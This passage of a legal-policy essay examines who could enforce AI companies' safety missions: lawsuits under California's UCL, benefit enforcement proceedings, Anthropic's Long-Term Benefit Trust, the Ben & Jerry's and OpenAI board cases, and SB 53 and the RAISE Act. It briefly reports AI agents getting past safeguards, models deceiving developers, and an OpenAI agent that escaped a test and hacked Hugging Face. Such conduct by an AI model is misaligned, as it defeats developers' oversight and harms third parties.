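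The nonprofits' best reply is to distinguish the nursing-home case, where the judge could leave the problem to an agency with the power to solve it. No agency can order a US company to stop training a dangerous model. ABC News reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, calls for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes. The nonprofits can also argue that California's legislature did act, because it wrote the UCL broadly to cover practices no one had thought of yet.

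This reply justifies a court order to stop specific illegal conduct. It is a less convincing argument for letting one trial judge decide how capable AI should become, particularly when a new Congress is about to take office and may regulate AI.

### Free speech and federal law

The companies could also argue that the order would violate the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech, and chatbots mostly produce words. An order against publishing a model before anyone has used it might look like a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never allow. But the law is unsettled: in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to say at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

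The nonprofits would answer that breaking into a database is conduct, not speech, even when it is done with software. That argument should support an order against hacking. A ban on developing any more capable system is harder to defend, because it would also cover a model whose only improvement was writing better essays.

Federal *preemption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, looks like a weaker defense for now. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law for the UCL to conflict with. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't cancel a state statute without authority from Congress. A voluntary accord doesn't override state law either. Preemption could quickly become a stronger defense if Congress passed an AI law that barred suits like this one.

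The companies have a better federal argument, which is that the Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in the others. The order would affect customers in all 50 states and perhaps data centers far from California. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. The nonprofits could also point out that four of the five developers make their decisions in California. SpaceX could more easily argue that its work happens in other states, and California's courts presume that the UCL doesn't govern conduct outside the state.

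### Could a judge supervise the order?

To enforce a ban on "more capable" systems, a judge would have to decide what the phrase means. It's unclear whether a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking is more capable. A company might also improve an old model without training a new one, by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. The parties would argue about every release, each with its own experts and tests.

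The limit would also differ for each company. If one had a powerful unreleased model on November 12, the order would apparently let it release that model, while a competitor without one would have to stay behind. Developers outside the case, including those in other countries, could continue as before.

The second part of the order would also be hard to apply. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug is plainly directing the work. If she tells a team of agents to find ways of making training cheaper and checks the results a week later, the agents have done most of the research, but the company could say a human was in charge.

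The plaintiffs can reply that judges often grant a narrower order than the one requested. A court could appoint an expert to define capability with a fixed set of tests, or drop the capability limit and forbid the companies from running hacking tests on any system connected to the internet. The plaintiffs can also show that stopping is possible. After Florida asked for an order against OpenAI in September, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI could use the same pause to argue that no order is needed, although it could end the pause at any time.

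A settlement could create an antitrust problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing those four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. If all five defendants settled the nonprofits' case by promising to slow down together, someone might challenge that promise on the same ground. The defendants would be safer settling separately or obeying an order imposed by a judge.

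If the judge lets the case go forward, the nonprofits can demand the companies' records of other incidents, including those no newspaper has reported, well before the court issues any order. Those records might show how often agents get past their safeguards and what the companies did about it. They might also show that most incidents were trivial, which would hurt the case but still be worth knowing.

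## Who else could be given power to enforce the mission?

The nonprofits that sued in San Francisco relied on a law about business practices because no law lets them enforce an AI company's mission directly. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that he knew of "no way for the public interest to sue you" over the mission. Legislatures could create a way to sue, and companies could voluntarily give outsiders power over their missions.

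Proposals for doing this differ on five points:

- who holds the power;
- what lets them use it;
- what they can order;
- whether they can act before anyone gets hurt;
- who checks them.

Some proposals only add plaintiffs, who would still have to overcome the PBC safe harbor. Others would let someone step in before a disaster, but that person could also misuse the power.

### The Model Act's enforcement proceeding

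Most states with benefit corporations based their statutes on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template promoted by B Lab, instead of copying Delaware. The template creates a special lawsuit, the *benefit enforcement proceeding*, for claims that a company failed to pursue its public benefit or that its directors broke their duties under the act. The following may bring one:

- the company itself;
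- shareholders with at least 2% of a class of shares (California's version lets any shareholder sue);
- a director;
- owners of at least 5% of a parent company;
- anyone else the company names in its articles or bylaws.

Under the last item, an AI company could name a university or a safety research group as an enforcer, even one that owns no stock. The enforcer could seek an injunction, but the model act does not let it collect damages from the company for neglecting the public benefit.

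Few companies have a reason to give a critic the right to sue them. A company that did grant this right could pick a friendly enforcer, or later amend its articles to remove an unfriendly one. Enforcement proceedings of any kind have been extremely rare since Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010.

A Delaware company can't copy this part of the model act, because section 367 bars balancing suits by anyone below the ownership threshold and a charter can't override the statute. Anthropic could still get a similar result by giving an independent group enough stock to bring a balancing claim, though the group would have to overcome the safe harbor.

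A contract could do more. Suppose Anthropic promised a university that it would not release a model until an outside laboratory had tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen. If Anthropic broke the promise, the university could ask a court to enforce it. The safe harbor would not apply, because it protects directors from suits over their judgment, and the university would be suing the company for breaking a promise.

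### Would outsiders use the power?

A right to sue is of little use if nobody wants to pay for the lawsuit. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, addresses this problem in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), which he wrote after Musk's first suit against OpenAI. He argues that a board protected from its investors may still stray from the mission, so someone outside the company needs both the power to intervene and a strong incentive to do so.

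Tallarita doubts that the existing candidates have both. Attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's duties, but he thinks they are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Musk had plenty of motivation but had to guess at much of what happened inside OpenAI. Tallarita therefore also wants AI labs to disclose their ownership, executive pay and major contracts as fully as listed companies do.

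He sees only a limited role for contracts. They can forbid particular transactions, such as selling technology to a for-profit company, but they can't specify when to fire a chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue in a situation nobody foresaw. A company bound by too many fixed rules also couldn't compete.

Tallarita borrows James Madison's idea that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", but he does not design a specific incentive and says the problem may be insoluble. One possible incentive is a reward like the one in the federal False Claims Act, which lets a private person who successfully sues over fraud against the government receive up to 30% of the money recovered. An AI company could similarly agree to pay a nonprofit $500 million if arbitrators found that the company had released a model without running a test it had promised. The potential payment would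 give the nonprofit good reason to investigate and lawyers good reason to help.

It would also have a reason to exaggerate, as some lawyers did under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) before Proposition 64. Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss it is supposed to cover. The reward would apply only to promises specific enough for an arbitrator to judge, so a company could run every promised test and still release a dangerous model.

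### Shareholder pressure after a listing

In *Coming Soon*, a summary of a longer report, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque says that selling shares to the public will make this worse, but will also give advocates two tools: shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

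Activists often start with a *shareholder proposal*, a resolution for the company's annual meeting. Under thresholds the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a shareholder can submit one after holding $25,000 of stock for a year or $2,000 for three years. The commission began reconsidering the rule in 2025. Under the 2020 thresholds, someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 could not submit a proposal until at least November 2027.

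Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, and at Anthropic the founders' company could defeat one on its own. Strong support from the other shareholders might still embarrass the board into explaining a decision.

State AI laws could strengthen securities suits. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) point out in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that anyone can now compare the reports these laws require with what a company tells its investors. If a developer told a state that its safeguards often failed but told shareholders that they worked well, investors could use the state report as evidence that the company had misled them. They would still need the share price to fall before they could collect damages, so these suits would mostly encourage honesty.

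### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

A company can also give power to people whom its investors did not choose, as Anthropic did with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expresses the usual worry that such people will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that these "guardians", as they call them, may do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much. They describe guardians as "agents without principals" because guardians answer to nobody but themselves.

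Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer-goods company Unilever agreed to share control with an 11-member board when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever filled two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

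For about 20 years, the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board made this decision over Unilever's objections because it considered sales in the West Bank inconsistent with the company's values. Israeli law did not let Zinger stop selling in the West Bank while still selling in Israel.

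At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. In June 2022, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the right to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he likes. The directors had tried to end those sales but instead helped make them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this combined harm to investors and the mission "double trouble".

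The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. They have challenged the changes in court.

The paper makes a good case that the directors defeated their own purpose, but its evidence of harm to investors is weaker. Unilever reported disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott, and the paper's source for the fall in its share price is a news report with a headline attributing the fall to rising commodity prices. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20–26 billion, but over several months, when many other things could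 have affected the price. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The directors did win some concessions in a later settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and then $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the board's authority. The company's historical mission included sustainable farming and philanthropy, and its articles called that mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, one remedy would be to keep the guardians but let a court decide quickly whether they have exceeded their mandate.

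### OpenAI's board in 2023

The paper's second example is OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, apparently in part over safety concerns. When an executive protested that the board could not let the company die, a director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

Three days later, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors left. The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but it could not stop the staff from taking their skills elsewhere. Staff could also threaten to leave if a court ordered a company to follow its mission.

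It is harder to say whether the firing made AI more dangerous. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", partly because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. But those companies might turn out to be more careful than OpenAI, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without Altman.

Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Guardians failed at two of the three, which is a bad record, but the sample is very small. Fried and Reiter also accept that a guardian who costs investors money while advancing the mission may be doing what the founders intended.

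### How stockholders can remove Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trust includes what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust agreement without the trustees' consent, and so could presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they chose. The charter contains no such power. According to loops, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock before the listing required the trust's consent, so stockholders who wanted to get around the trustees had to amend the trust agreement.

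In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), three of the trust's legal advisers defend this power as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. They say the required majority grows over time because the company will learn from experience and its commitment to the mission will matter more as its technology becomes more powerful.

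Fried and Reiter think the threat of removal will usually restrain the trustees. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike the guardians' plans, "I expect the guardians will back off." He and Reiter doubt that investors would remove the trustees when humanity was actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

That assumes investors can tell when the danger is real. In the pathogen example, they would see a competitor making money from a similar model but would not have read the safety team's memo. Trustees who expected to lose a vote might not support directors who wanted to wait.

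*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concluded, outside investors may threaten the trustees less than Fried and Reiter thought in May, and management may threaten them more. Founders who care about safety could protect the trustees from impatient investors, but the trustees would have trouble restraining the founders.

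Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that becoming a PBC does not make directors accountable to the public or give them the right incentives. The trustees can choose directors without worrying about their own wealth. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls the trust "a promising early step", though unproven under shareholder pressure. The trust's legal advisers describe it as "a kind of modest experiment".

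A removable trust is probably better for the public than no trust, and many investors would have refused to fund a company whose trustees they could never remove. Trustees can also replace directors before a model hurts anyone, without proving anything to a judge. But few companies seem likely to copy this arrangement. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not copy it when they left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies protect the public very little if competitors quickly take over any business those companies give up.

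### An enforcer for the trust

Delaware law lets the creator of a purpose trust name someone to enforce it. Jersey, an island where many foreign trusts have their legal home, requires its noncharitable purpose trusts to have an enforcer who is not a trustee. Anthropic gave the power to enforce its trust to itself and to large, long-term stockholders, whose wishes the trustees may sometimes need to resist.

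It could instead have chosen a retired judge or a research institute as the enforcer, with a budget and a right to see the trustees' records. The enforcer could then have gone to court over the trust's empty board seat. It would be less dangerous than the Ben & Jerry's directors because it could only ask a judge to act.

She would also have less power to prevent a disaster, because she could make the trustees follow the agreement but could not order Anthropic to delay a model. Fried and Reiter point out that the trust's purposes match the three interests a PBC must balance, including stockholders' financial interests. Trustees could therefore defend almost any choice of director.

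### A regulator of company purpose

Since 2005, Britain has had a public regulator for *community interest companies*, businesses that exist to benefit a community. There are tens of thousands of them, mostly small, such as village shops and nurseries. To qualify, a company must show that a reasonable person might consider its activities beneficial to the community. It files a public report every year and can generally pay no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends to private investors.

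If a company stops pursuing its purpose or its managers run it badly, the regulator can:

- investigate it or order an audit;
- sue in its name;
- appoint or remove directors;
- install a manager;
- ask a court to wind it up.

The regulator can act before anyone is harmed. The governing statute limits the use of these powers to what is necessary to maintain confidence in this type of company, and companies can appeal.

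An American version could give a state official some of the power over Anthropic that attorneys general already have over OpenAI through its nonprofit parent. Lawmakers could leave out the dividend cap, because a cap would scare off the investors that AI companies need. The regulator would need expensive technical staff. A company that disliked a state regulator's decisions could also move to another state, though a federal regulator would avoid this problem.

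The vagueness of the missions would cause more trouble, since a reasonable person might think almost any useful AI model benefits humanity. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) proposes requiring PBCs to adopt specific, measurable goals with deadlines and submit to independent audits. A regulator could easily tell whether a company had met a goal such as "complete outside biosecurity tests before every release". Marquis also wants each company to have a chief ethics officer with authority to halt a product. That officer could act before a release but would need protection from being fired for it.

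Marquis's July 2025 essay describes xAI as a PBC, though xAI had quietly given up that status more than a year earlier. A regulator should probably make companies announce such a change, since even a scholar of corporate governance could miss it.

Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) proposes a smaller reform, requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee. A committee would make it more likely that a director saw a warning, but Boeing's safety committee did not prevent the door plug blowout.

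### Safety duties set by statute

A legislature can also regulate the danger directly, whatever the company's charter says. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, both do this. Their main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models use the most computing power, so they cover Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

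| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general; a new state office oversees developers |
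| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections for safety staff | The state's general whistleblower law |

California's attorney general can already sue a developer that skips a test it promised in its plan, because the duties apply before any disaster. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model was likely to hurt anyone, and could probably also use the UCL to seek an order making the developer follow its plan.

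The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Lévesque cites revenue of $33.2 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes.

SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than its purpose might suggest. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer must report it on that ground only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also count as a reportable incident, but not during a test designed to bring out that behavior. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the hack.

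The whistleblower rules may do more good than the penalties. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and generally pass these reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

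In the pathogen example, the researcher could use that channel if the chief executive kept her memo from the board. The directors might not see the memo until after the release, but she could go to the attorney general immediately.

Neither statute forbids releasing a dangerous model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without it.

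### Who could stop a dangerous release?

| Who holds the power | What lets them use it | What they can do | Can they act before harm? | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer named in a charter | Neglect of the public benefit | Ask a court for an order | Yes, if they can prove a breach | The court |
| Outsider with a reward | A broken promise | Claim payment | Only if the promise covers the danger | An arbitrator or court |
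| Shareholder activists | Owning enough stock for long enough | Propose a resolution | Yes, but only through pressure | Other shareholders |
| Mission trustees | Their own judgment | Replace directors | Yes | Whoever can remove them |
| Enforcer of a purpose trust | A breach by the trustees | Ask a court to correct it | Yes, indirectly | The court |
| Regulator of company purpose | Mismanagement or neglect of the purpose | Replace directors or install a manager | Yes | Courts and the legislature |
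| Attorney general under a safety statute | A broken safety rule | Seek penalties and perhaps an order | Yes, if a rule covers the conduct | Courts and voters |

Suppose the board has read the pathogen memo and plans to release the model in a week. An enforcer named in the charter would have seven days to learn of the plan, hire lawyers and persuade a judge, and she would probably lose under the safe harbor because the directors were informed. Anthropic's trustees could call the directors immediately and threaten to replace them. The trustees might choose not to, and they could directly replace only the directors they had elected.

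A regulator would have stronger powers, but one careful decision to accept a risk doesn't look much like mismanagement. An attorney general could intervene if the release broke the company's published safety plan. If the plan allowed the release, she would need a law like the one New York dropped, and would still have to prove that the risk was unreasonable.
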